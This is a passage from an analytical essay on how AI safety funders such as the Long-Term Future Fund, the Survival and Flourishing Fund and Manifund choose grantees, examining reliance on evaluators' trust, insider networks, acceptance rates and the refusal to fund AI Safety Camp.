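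Limited time also makes it harder for evaluators to form strong convictions about proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund received more than 200 applications in its 2026 round and expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or roughly nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz wrote that he spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours initially and lets them ignore fields they do not know, which should help a specialist look closely at a strange proposal.

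Lightcone Commons also lets funders invite direct grantors, who can make grants immediately and on their own. If evaluators in the next round fund the same project, their money first repays the grantor. A grantor who spots good projects early can therefore keep backing new ones, but one whose choices no evaluator ever funds will run out of money unless a funder tops up the budget.

An unconventional project on Lightcone Commons can get funding with the support of only one evaluator, as long as a funder trusts that evaluator. For now, Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring with them, and evaluators earn a small share of the money they direct. He advises funders who do not already trust any evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates. How much money each evaluator controls therefore depends on their reputation. Habryka expected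 the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due by about 22 October 2026, so the platform has no results yet.

### Unusual grants and the reasons for them

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants worth $1.65 million, gives managers' reasons for several unusual ones. The fund gave $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who published mainly on the Alignment Forum, to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that the concepts people use are such natural features of the world that almost any trained model would learn similar ones. Wentworth had argued that if the hypothesis is true, there is a real chance that a model would turn out aligned by default.

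Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, found the project very exciting, but he wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not. He thought researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others doubt. He added that two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were very positive about Wentworth's work.

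Wentworth did not need a champion among the fund's six managers, because four of them gave his application the maximum score. A fifth gave a lower score and the sixth did not score it. On the scale that the LTFF later described, four scores of +5 and one of −5 would average 3.0, which is above even the 2.9 threshold of 2023. His agenda may have looked odd to machine-learning academics, but the fund's managers liked it, and his referees worked on the same kind of theory. The report came out just after the grant, so it does not cover whether the work succeeded.

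Alexander Turner's grants fit the defence better. Turner worked on impact measures, ways to quantify an AI system's side effects so that designers can limit them. In 2019 Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and several researchers he spoke to agreed. He recommended $30,000 anyway because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics from textbooks, asked for criticism in public and quickly produced new ideas. Habryka also relied on other researchers who were excited about impact measures, and wrote that without their endorsement he would have recommended a smaller grant or none.

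The LTFF gave Turner another $30,000 in 2020 and again in 2021. By the second grant, Habryka was still sceptical but "substantially more open" to the approach. He also said it is generally better to fund a promising idea that many people doubt than one everybody knows is good, because somebody else will probably pay for the latter. This is the best-documented outcome among these cases, since the research made a sceptical evaluator more open to it. However, this is only his opinion, and Turner also had university support because he did the work during a doctorate.

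Other grants had weaker results or none yet. Tegan McCaslin received $80,401, her third grant, to continue research on forecasting AI progress. Her earlier grants had produced a report comparing primate and bird brains, and a draft on how efficiently evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, suspected that many academics would dismiss such work as too speculative. He liked it, but thought that both studies had very few data points and that McCaslin's research deserved more attention. Logan Strohl received $80,000 to develop a method of patient observation for researchers facing confusing, ill-defined questions. Habryka thought it very likely that the project would produce little of value, but Strohl had many strong references and had impressed him when they worked together at workshops.

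The managers sometimes counted a collaborator's reputation in an applicant's favor. David Reber asked for $3,273 to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen had co-designed. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project, but applied his tenure argument to Cohen, who would be working with Reber. By contrast, Marc-Everin Carauleanu was "pretty unknown to all of us". He received $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans, mainly because Hubinger found the idea exciting and liked him in conversation, though Hubinger also had some experience with Carauleanu's intended collaborator.

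Karnofsky's ideal officer is excited by an idea that others reject, whereas Habryka and Hubinger doubted the ideas of Turner and Reber but trusted the researchers themselves. That kind of trust also protects researchers from the evaluator's own opinions. A researcher with something like tenure has less reason to echo those opinions, which answers part of the complaint about conformity. But only people whose past work the managers already admired could get this protection. Carauleanu, who had no track record, needed a project that Hubinger liked.

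These six grants came to $231,165, or 14% of the round. The LTFF gave almost twice as much, $450,000, to a doctoral student and a new laboratory at Cambridge, both more conventional recipients, although it expected to recover up to $120,000 of the laboratory's grant.

### Friends, hits and missing refusals

In the example, where the scores are 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the 10 could come from an evaluator who sees something colleagues have missed or from one who is helping a friend. The S-process would fund the plan either way. Suppose champions acting on insight are right 60% of the time and champions helping friends are never right. The unconventional grants will still average more than the bar of 5 if friends receive less than about 44% of them, and will do better than the conventional plan if friends receive less than about 22%. So a funder can tolerate some favouritism, but it has to know roughly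 how much there is.

Written reasons would help colleagues tell a brilliant grant from a favour, but Karnofsky thought the case for the best grants often depends on knowledge that is hard to summarise. If he was right, colleagues will find it hard to tell the difference at the time and will have to wait for results.

When most grants fail, it takes many of them to tell a good evaluator from a worse one. If one evaluator's grants succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 5% of the time, a funder who keeps only evaluators with at least two successes in 20 grants would drop the better one 39% of the time and keep the worse one 26% of the time. This assumes that everyone can recognise a success, which is often untrue in alignment. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study to count Open Philanthropy's hits and offered $1,500 to anyone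 who would carry it out.

Coefficient Giving counts the push for housing reform in American cities and campaigns against cages on chicken farms among its successes. Its best scientific example is David Baker's laboratory, which it began supporting in 2017, when Baker was struggling to find sustained funding for applying machine learning to protein design. He shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The funder also admits disappointments, such as gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives. None of the successes it names is an alignment grant, and Baker was already a leader in his field, so we can learn little from his case about unknown researchers with strange ideas.

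Even a clear success in alignment would not show that project review would have refused the work. In giving their reasons for the six grants, the managers never mentioned a rejection by a review panel. Eth's remark about academics was his own impression, and studies of whether panels mark down novel proposals concern other sciences. In late 2024 an LTFF manager described more concretely what other funders would not do. The manager wrote that many large funders set high minimum grants and kept to narrow research areas, and that some worried about publicity or had ties to AI companies. One Schmidt Futures programme on AI safety, according to the manager, excluded research on catastrophic risks.

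These are good reasons for a fund to make small grants and accept odd topics, but not to judge the person instead of the plan. A fund with published criteria could also set a low minimum grant size and a broad scope. Amon Elders, the doctoral student in the 2021 round, had five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge, but British funding rules and early deadlines shut him out of most other sources of funding. An ordinary review panel would probably have been willing to fund him if one had been open to him at the right time.

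The manager's point about AI companies is harder to answer this way. Researchers who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to criticise it, and a funder independent of the companies can support those who do criticise it. Published criteria could also protect these critics, but only if the people who wrote the criteria were willing to displease the companies.

An evaluator who believes in unusual work cannot always protect it. The grants that excited Parikh most were often legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he found himself considering only grants the Centre could handle, as he wrote in the notice from EA Funds.

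## Who received the grants

In 2019 a forum user noticed that the LTFF's early grants for independent research had not gone mostly to forum writers. We would expect them to have done so if evaluators favour people whose posts they read.

### Forum writers in 2019

The user looked at the LTFF's April and August rounds and found that most people with grants for independent AI safety research seemed to have little or no online presence, though some might have been using pseudonyms. The only exceptions the user knew of were Alex Turner and David Manheim. The user would have been most excited to fund people who left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger.

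The user suggested several explanations. Forum writers might not be applying, or people who worked in private might be better or have stronger credentials, such as success in mathematics contests. Fund managers might also respond better to people they met in person, or might not follow online discussions closely.

A fund manager replied that the first explanation was mostly right. The LTFF had received few applications from active online contributors, and the manager was usually excited when one applied. Some grantees had come through Alex Zhu, then also a manager, who had networked a lot with people interested in alignment. The manager who replied acknowledged that this "tends to select on some slightly different things" but thought the results were good, given who had applied.

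One of the five overlooked writers also answered. They had applied once, without much effort, when they had published nothing and had little need for the money, and the fund rejected them. They were about to apply seriously but still had no references, because they knew few researchers. They guessed that people who post online are slightly more isolated than others, since someone with colleagues can get feedback at work, but they didn't think this explained much.

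Another commenter thought that most alignment researchers rarely posted, and that people who attended private retreats or visited places such as MIRI were better on average than those who wrote on LessWrong. If anything, the commenter expected Habryka, who ran LessWrong, to lean towards its users. The first user replied that private discussions were hard to get into. The user had not been invited to some workshops and found others too expensive to be worth the journey.

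The exchange is evidence against the charge that the LTFF favoured forum writers, at least in 2019. It gives some support to the charge that the fund favoured insiders, because some grantees came through a manager's personal networking, while at least one forum writer lacked references. But if few forum writers applied, their absence from the grantees shows little about how managers would have judged them, and only the fund could see who had applied.

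Two of the five later received a grant or a position from the same fund. Wentworth got his grant in 2021, and Hubinger, a guest manager in that round, later became a permanent manager and then left. Writing in public had evidently not excluded them. However, both had ties to MIRI by then, so neither was an outsider known only for posts.

Turner, one of the two exceptions, became a regular grantee. After his grants from 2019 to 2021, the LTFF gave him $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship and approved $220,000 in 2023 for a year of research. Habryka still disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but wrote that these were "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years."

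### The April 2019 round

The LTFF's managers explained their April 2019 grants in unusual detail. They recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150 from almost 100 applications, and the manager most excited about each grant generally wrote its explanation.

The managers cited other people's opinions in many of their explanations. They funded Shahar Avin, who studied AI strategy through role-play, partly because "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him." An academic they trusted had a good impression of Lucius Caviola, a psychologist. Habryka did not know Lauren Lee well enough to evaluate her work on rationality, but people he trusted had reviewed it favourably.

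Zhu recommended three people doing independent "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. He wrote that each had promising research directions and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. One of them, Anand Srinivasan, had co-founded a software company with him. Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three people's work, so members of the same community would check his judgement later.

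When a commenter asked why the fund rejected applications, one reason Habryka gave was "The plan seemed good, but I had no way of assessing the applicant" without time he did not have. He thought this probably explained why the grants leaned towards people the managers had dealt with before. This is strong evidence for the critics because it comes from a manager describing his own decisions.

Habryka then qualified this, saying he had never interacted directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote about. He said it mattered a lot whether applicants had a second-degree connection to the managers or had shown good judgement in public discussions. One applicant, for example, had the economist Tyler Cowen as a referee. Habryka had exchanged emails with Cowen only once, but trusted him somewhat because of his published work and his record as a grantmaker. Strangers to the managers could therefore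 get grants if they knew somebody whose judgement the managers respected.

A few grantees had less than that. Mikhail Yagudin received $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel meant to teach scientific thinking, to competitors at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka did not know him and had seen no strong endorsement of his team. He recommended the grant because he liked the idea, the team was working with groups that had done similar projects, and he thought little could go wrong. The grant drew some of the harshest comments in the discussion, several of which criticized the lack of evidence for the project.

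Another commenter wanted the fund either to find time to vet strangers or to judge proposals without knowing who wrote them. Habryka thought a manager needed at least five more hours, and often ten, to investigate an applicant from scratch, and he expected the average grant to do harm if managers skipped this. He estimated the extra work for the whole round at 250 to 500 hours, which would have occupied two or three of the five managers full-time for a month. Filtering out weak applications first might have halved that.

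The fund could have afforded this. A commenter calculated that Habryka's estimates of staff costs implied about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would have cost $42,500, less than 5% of what the fund gave away. According to Habryka, the harder problem was that very few people had shown good judgement in this field, and nearly all of them had other full-time jobs.

The round also included a small test of whether letting individual managers champion grants changes what a fund supports. The managers first voted on applications, but some disliked the results because the highest scores went to grants that everyone thought vaguely good and perhaps nobody was excited about. They switched to a method in which each manager could allocate 15% of the budget as they chose unless a colleague vetoed the grant, and could propose uses for a larger share. The switch added one grant and removed another.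 The managers had already discussed the applications, so the two methods were not independent, but the small change still gives little support to the idea that separate budgets rescue many unusual projects.

One commenter estimated that 20 of the 23 grants, worth $673,150, went to projects that individual donors and large funders would have missed. The commenter counted every grant except those to three established organisations, without checking whether anyone else had considered the other 20. The grants were small and unusual by large funders' standards, but that doesn't show how the fund treated equally unusual projects from people it didn't know.

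### Acceptance rates at the LTFF

Applications grew quickly after the fund replaced its three yearly rounds with a form that anyone could submit at any time.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | almost 100 | 23 | about a quarter | $0.9 million |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million |

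The fund found eight times as many grantees in about two years, which would have been difficult if it had served a closed circle. But its acceptance rate rose mostly because a larger budget let the managers set a lower funding bar in 2022. When money became scarcer, they calculated that their new, higher bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

Growth also changed how the managers worked. Bergal wrote in 2023 that by default only one manager looked at most applications, and that she gave a second opinion. She felt the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine." When several managers score an application, it is more likely that one of them knows the applicant's field or referees. With a single evaluator, that depends much more on which manager gets the application.

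More applicants did not necessarily mean more outsiders. One manager, discussing the grants of 2022 and early 2023, wrote that "almost all of our grantees are enmeshed with" the effective-altruist and longtermist community and meaningfully influenced by it. A former manager, who had left for lack of time, said she had not returned because she had become sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision." She wanted the fund to hire full-time managers from a wider pool, and thought many people could do the work well.

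These two remarks are the best evidence that the LTFF's grantees were mostly insiders or close to it, and they came from managers rather than disappointed applicants. Neither manager gave a count, though, and belonging to a community is a much looser tie than knowing an evaluator. Many applicants presumably joined the community because they wanted to work on these problems.

The grants have also become harder for outsiders to check. Bergal stopped requiring managers to write detailed explanations of grants, as they had in earlier years, and the fund published a database instead. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Most anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, and managers thought people early in their careers had reasonable grounds for not wanting to be publicly linked to the community.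 Bergal thought dropping compulsory reports had brought better grant opportunities, but accepted that others might weigh this differently.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round in which twelve Recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn on $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Roughly $29 million of it went to AI. Six Recommenders worked in a Main Track, three in a Fairness Track and three in a Freedom Track, but all could assess any eligible application. The ten largest recommendations made up 38% of the total.

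The table shows how much each track recommended for each applicant, so it tests the champion defence better than the 2019 round does. Of its 88 entries, 33 received money from the Recommenders of only one track, as the S-process is meant to allow. But they received only about $5.5 million, or 16% of the total, and most of the money went to applicants that at least two tracks supported.

Several research groups depended almost wholly on one track:

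| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all Recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

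The mean recommender (last column) recommended nothing for the first four groups. This does not prove that the average Recommender thought them worthless, because the mean recommender directed only $3.58 million, and a group that has already received $1 million from one track has less need for more. Still, these groups would probably have received much less if Tallinn had followed the average alone.

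A conflict of interest could also explain the Main Track's small contribution to MIRI, because Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help to lead MIRI, were Recommenders on that track. MIRI's grant shows that one track can support a group that the others pass over, but MIRI is one of the oldest organisations in the field, and the evaluators already knew of it.

Wentworth had broader support, as did David Lorell, James Payor and the Eisenstat Research Program, three other recipients named after individual researchers outside universities. All four received money from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the average, for a total of about $1.28 million. Their funding did not depend on a single supporter on this panel, whatever machine-learning academics might think of their work.

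The clearest case of a champion overcoming objections is outside alignment. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed it. The LTFF averages its managers' scores, so two managers who expected harm would probably have stopped the grant there.

The grants depended as much on Tallinn's opinion of the Recommenders as on the Recommenders' opinions of applicants. The three Recommenders in the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, more than three times the top of the range the fund had announced for them. The three in the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, which was below their announced range. Mowshowitz, one of the Freedom Track Recommenders, had also been a Recommender in 2021. Applicants whose work appealed mainly to the Fairness Track were therefore competing for much less money.

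### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows who chose each grant and often why. Since the programme began, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million.

About half of these 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, and the small grants made up about 9% of the money. They paid for such things as a student's trip to a conference, a poster, or a few weeks of work. The eight largest projects received $1.1 million, more than half of the total. A newcomer could get something from the programme, but most of the money went to groups with an established team or a regrantor who knew their work well.

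The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave $200,000 and wrote, "I asked Forethought to apply." Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and explained that the group's ideas had strongly influenced his own safety research. Perez could judge the work by whether he had used it, and defenders of reputation-based funding want evaluators to have this kind of knowledge, but he could only have it about people whose work had already reached him.

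Regrantors also relied on colleagues' opinions. Joel Becker gave Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, $150,000 in two grants and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of its founder. Nobody else in the programme funded Lyptus. Becker also gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, $72,000 in four grants over six months.

Such repeat grants could reflect loyalty, or a regrantor seeing good results and paying for more. Lyptus's second grant does not help distinguish between these, because both of its grants were made in the same month. Becker did write that his original opinion of the founder had held up well, so he had at least gone back to check it.

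The best example of Manifund sheltering unconventional work is a project on acausal interactions, meaning cooperation or conflict between agents that cannot physically affect each other. Most machine-learning academics would probably find the topic strange. Three regrantors gave it a total of $80,000, half of it from Thomas Larsen, who had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things. Larsen was also the only regrantor to support a project on building models of the world that are separate from any AI agent, giving it $40,000. Defenders are right that this method funds odd research, but for the acausal project, the one where he described his checks, Larsen relied on trusted referees, much as the LTFF's managers had in 2019.

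Some money meant for less established people went elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers. He gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, which he noted was outside this category. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, writing that it had a harder time with the usual funders, and disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Lightcone received $135,000 from regrantors in total, on top of the $1,311,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for it in 2025.

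Five others among the twenty projects that received most from regrantors also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, including Forethought and AI Digest's parent organisation. So a second funder's support is not always an independent opinion. The evaluators overlap too. Larsen had been a guest manager at the LTFF. Austin Chen, who made dozens of small grants as a regrantor, had himself shared a $200,000 LTFF grant in 2022 to build Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. Within a few years, Chen and Hubinger went from being judged or overlooked by funders to choosing grantees themselves. This is evidence against a fixed circle, but it also means that people whom the earlier evaluators noticed go on to choose the next grantees.

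### What the records leave out

All these records describe successful applicants much better than unsuccessful ones.

| Record | Number of applications | Reasons for grants | Ties of refused applicants | Later work of refused applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, April 2019 | almost 100 | detailed | no | no |
| LTFF, 2022–23 | 878 | for some grants | no | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | no | no | no | no |
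| Manifund, 2025–26 | no | for many grants | no | no |

A list of grantees can't show whether applicants with ties to a fund were more likely to be accepted unless we also know how many refused applicants had such ties. Suppose 200 of the LTFF's 263 grantees in 2022–23 had known a manager or a manager's trusted contact. If 668 of the 878 applicants had such ties, the fund accepted 30% of those with ties and 30% of those without. If only 300 did, it accepted 67% of those with ties and 11% of those without.

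A few refusals are public because in 2019 the LTFF offered feedback to applicants who asked for it publicly. Jeffrey Ladish had applied for five months' funding to study how civilisation might recover from collapse. Habryka had talked to him several times, and people Habryka trusted had vouched for him. Habryka thought him a decent candidate for such research but doubted the topic's importance and did not recommend the grant, so good references were evidently not enough. Ladish later founded Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,133,000 for it in 2025. One case can't show whether the LTFF often missed good people, particularly as Ladish gave up the topic after studying it for a couple of months.

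In 2023 the LTFF's managers were also arranging retrospective evaluations, mainly by outsiders and especially of grants that paid people to learn new skills. Evaluating grantees would show whether they went on to do useful work, but not whether they did better than the applicants the fund rejected.

A table with one row for every application, funded or not, would settle the question. Each row would give the evaluators' scores, whether any evaluator or their trusted contacts already knew the applicant, how much the applicant had written on the forums, and what the applicant had produced three years later. Someone who did not know the applicants or the funding decisions would have to judge that later work. The names could stay private.

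Acceptance rates alone would not show whether evaluators favoured people they knew or had better information about them. That would require comparing the later work of acquaintances and strangers who were only just accepted. If the acquaintances' work was clearly worse, the evaluators had been favouring them, but if it was equally good, the evaluators had probably been using real information. To test the defence, the same table would need to mark applications on which the evaluators strongly disagreed, so that readers could see how often champions were right.

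The LTFF probably already has part of this table. It scored applications, and a score of 2.3 was enough for a grant in the summer of 2022 but not the next spring, because the bar had risen. Comparing the two groups would show what the grants achieved, at least near the bar. Based on the managers' 28% estimate and a total of about 250 grants for 2022, the comparison would include roughly 60 funded people. That is enough to detect a large difference, but probably too few to divide again into acquaintances and strangers.

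## Whether funders support people who disagree with the alignment community

Acausal interactions and natural abstractions may seem odd topics to machine-learning academics, but not to the evaluators who funded work on them. A funder that supports only this sort of unusual work is protecting its own community's ideas from outsiders. Paying someone who thinks the community is wrong is a harder test of a funder's openness to unconventional work.

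### Two kinds of heterodoxy

A researcher can disagree with most machine-learning academics, with most of the alignment community, or with both. Most of the academics assume, for example, that research should be about systems that already exist. Members of the alignment community believe, roughly, that AI systems much more capable than people may arrive fairly soon, that they could pursue aims nobody intended, with catastrophic results, and that research can help prevent this. Some people reject these beliefs because they think the danger is exaggerated. Others think the danger is real but that no research can remove it, so the only safe course is to stop building such systems.

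Funders who rely on reputation will probably find it harder to support people who disagree with the alignment community, because evaluators treat an applicant's opinions as evidence of how well the applicant reasons. Suppose an evaluator thinks that half of all applicants reason well, and that 10% of the good reasoners and 30% of the poor ones reject the community's main beliefs. When she learns that an applicant rejects them, her estimate of the chance that the applicant reasons well falls from 50% to 25%. If good reasoners actually reject these beliefs as often as poor ones do, she was wrong to lower her estimate. She is unlikely to discover the mistake, because she will have funded few people who reject the beliefs.

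Habryka supported Alexander Turner despite doubting his research directions, but this does not settle whether funders support people who disagree with the alignment community, because Turner was working on the problem that Habryka wanted solved.

### The refusal of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme that began in 2018. Newcomers join small teams for about three months to work on a project proposed by a research lead, who need not be an established researcher. For the ninth edition, which ran in early 2024, the organisers Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors chose projects separately. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he accepted only projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. He also welcomed people who thought only that safety research was behind schedule, or that AI companies were doing increasing harm. Linsefors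 thought alignment was probably possible but needed more time.

Most of the projects were in Linsefors's half. She accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might help and no large risk of harm, an approach she called "lets try everything". She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that people would find it only if they could follow their own ideas.

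The LTFF had funded earlier camps, and Habryka later said he felt good about those grants. When the camp applied again, for what he recalled as its 2023 edition, he recommended against funding it and later explained why in a public comment. He had mostly evaluated the research leads and their teams, and he was unexcited about almost all of them. The camp planned to rely more on its leads than before, and he thought their quality was markedly lower than in past years, so he did not want to assume that the new camp would do as well as the old ones. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them.

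These reasons concern the people and their research directions, not Ellen's opinions. But an evaluator who is unexcited by most directions will nearly always reject a programme designed to include directions that evaluators find unexciting. Linsefors and Habryka disagreed about whether anyone should choose directions at all.

The organisers ran the ninth edition unpaid, with about 130 participants working on 26 projects. In January 2024 they announced that it might be the last. One donor had given €5,000 and others had offered $7,000 through Manifund. They needed $28,000 on Manifund to run a minimal tenth edition.

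The appeal started an argument about whether the camp worked. One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing, noting that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later and that neither had appeared at a top conference. Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value was in training people, and that some participants later got into MATS, the more selective programme. In preliminary results, Arb Research estimated that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. Even the higher figure is below the LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023. However, the camp paid Arb for the assessment, one of Arb's staff had attended early camps, and a count of researchers does not measure the quality of their research.

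Several people in these discussions treated the refusals as evidence against the camp, which could mislead them if some funders were following others. Suppose a donor thinks the camp has a 50% chance of being worth funding, and that funders refuse bad projects twice as often as good ones. After three independent refusals, the donor's estimate should fall to 11%, but if two of the funders had simply followed the first, it should fall only to 33%. A field-builder who had attended the camp reported meeting dozens of people who liked it but thought somewhat less of it because it lacked funding, without knowing why it did.

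### Whether a leader's views put funders off

While the camp was raising money again, Habryka gave a different main reason for not supporting it himself. He thought calls to stop AI, which Ellen supported, were "pretty reasonable", but he objected to Ellen's arguments that advanced AI can never be controlled, which he said he could not make sense of, and to how confidently Ellen stated them. He had also heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated about the camp because of Ellen. He thought the recent camps had done more harm than good, though he was not very confident.

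Linsefors answered that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that research leads ran their projects with little involvement from the organisers. She doubted that many people stayed away because of Ellen. The €5,000 came from a researcher at Apollo Research who had attended the 2022 camp. He had argued with Ellen at length about the same claims and remained unconvinced, but he still thought the camp had been fantastic and wanted to support it again.

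Ellen made a procedural complaint, that Habryka had published a verdict without the argument behind it. He said this is especially damaging when the person judging has authority and the verdict protects the community's existing opinions. Habryka replied that people had spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback, and that if this was not enough to justify a judgement, nobody could ever be judged.

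Habryka's reply seems fair as a rule for one evaluator, who cannot argue indefinitely, but it does not answer Ellen's worry about the system as a whole. Habryka thought he was rejecting bad reasoning, while Ellen thought the community was rejecting an unwelcome conclusion. An outsider would have to work through the technical argument to know who was right, and very few donors will do that.

Open Philanthropy also refused to fund the camp. The field-builder suggested that Open Philanthropy could not risk being associated with Ellen's public stances. The head of the team that had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in protests with a group called Stop AI had not been a factor, and that the team was unlikely to give much weight to such involvement on its own. The team head did not give the actual reason for the refusal.

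The organisers accepted that Ellen's image made fundraising harder, but Linsefors said there would be no camp without him. She did not want to restructure the programme around guesses about what funders wanted, and invited funders to get in touch. She thought people wrongly assumed that anyone who could not get funded must have something wrong with them. In her view, the funders had particular tastes that most people in the field did not share.

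### Who paid for the camp

The camp survived, running its tenth edition on a reduced budget. For the eleventh, it asked for between $15,000, which would support ten projects without a full programme, and $300,000, which would cover stipends. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the camp $90,000 in 2025 and pledged to match up to $110,000 from other donors. For the twelfth edition, the camp sought $126,000 on Manifund to cover basic costs and used the matching offer to attract donors. It also promised to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously when people applied.

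Only the Freedom Track had recommended this $200,000. Mowshowitz, one of its Recommenders, had written publicly in late 2024 that if he backed a programme for bringing talent into the field, he would start with this one. The S-process worked here as its defenders say it does, although more than half of the money depended on other donors giving too.

The fund had also supported a thesis that the alignment community mostly rejects. AI Safety Camp lists about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there, about half of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two of the fund's grants, of $170,000 and $135,000, were for "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", the argument that artificial general intelligence cannot be kept safe in the long run. Forum readers had voted down writing on the argument by its main author, a former Pentagon engineer. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher,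 expected scientists in general to dismiss it too, so the work was probably unorthodox both within the alignment community and among scientists more broadly. Ellen called Christiano's comment somewhat hyperbolic and pointed out that Anders Sandberg, a researcher he had long worked with, had discussed the argument with its author for six hours.

By the time of the 2024 discussion, work on the thesis had already received $170,000, while the camp that had hosted it was trying to raise $28,000. This is one of the clearest examples of a fund supporting somebody who disagrees with the alignment community. We don't know which Recommenders supported the thesis or why. They may have found the argument convincing, or thought it was probably wrong but worth checking.

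### Sceptics who think the danger is exaggerated

Ellen and the former engineer think AI is more dangerous than their evaluators do. Both share the funders' goal of preventing an AI catastrophe and reject only the hope of a technical solution. A researcher who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control would be a stronger test of whether funders support people who disagree with them, but nobody in the dispute over the camp held that view.

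The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a Fairness Track in 2025, and its grants that year included $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. This shows that the fund's interests extend beyond preventing a catastrophe, but not that it supports people who reject the alignment community's beliefs, since a researcher can study fairness and have no opinion on whether advanced AI will seek power.

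A funder that exists to reduce a danger can gain from paying a few people who deny the danger, even if it thinks they are probably wrong. As an invented example, suppose a fund gives away $30 million a year and believes there is a 10% chance that one of its central assumptions is false, in which case the money does no good. A critic who costs $100,000 has a one in twenty chance of proving the error if it exists. The expected saving in the first year alone is 0.1 × 0.05 × $30 million, or $150,000, which is more than the critic costs. This gain depends on the fund being willing to change course if the critic proves it wrong.

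A critic would also need a champion among the evaluators. Jaan Tallinn's method helps because he picks people he respects who have quite different perspectives and gives them great freedom, as Habryka describes it in Lightcone Commons. The resulting grants range from longevity research to a campaign to give rivers legal rights. But the evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons at its launch include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Mowshowitz, Parikh and Habryka himself. These five disagree about a good deal, but none is known for thinking the danger from AI is exaggerated.

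### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Insiders can also lose funding despite an evaluator's trust. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Its leaders felt they had taken on too many causes. Good Ventures apologised to the grantees, said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and expected to miss significant opportunities.

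Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures*. He named only one of the areas, digital minds, which covers research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Commenters added wild animals, invertebrates and gene editing. Habryka said the decision also cut off Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded. He called the policy a "blacklist" of particular methods, associations and conclusions, and asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on the risk from AI.

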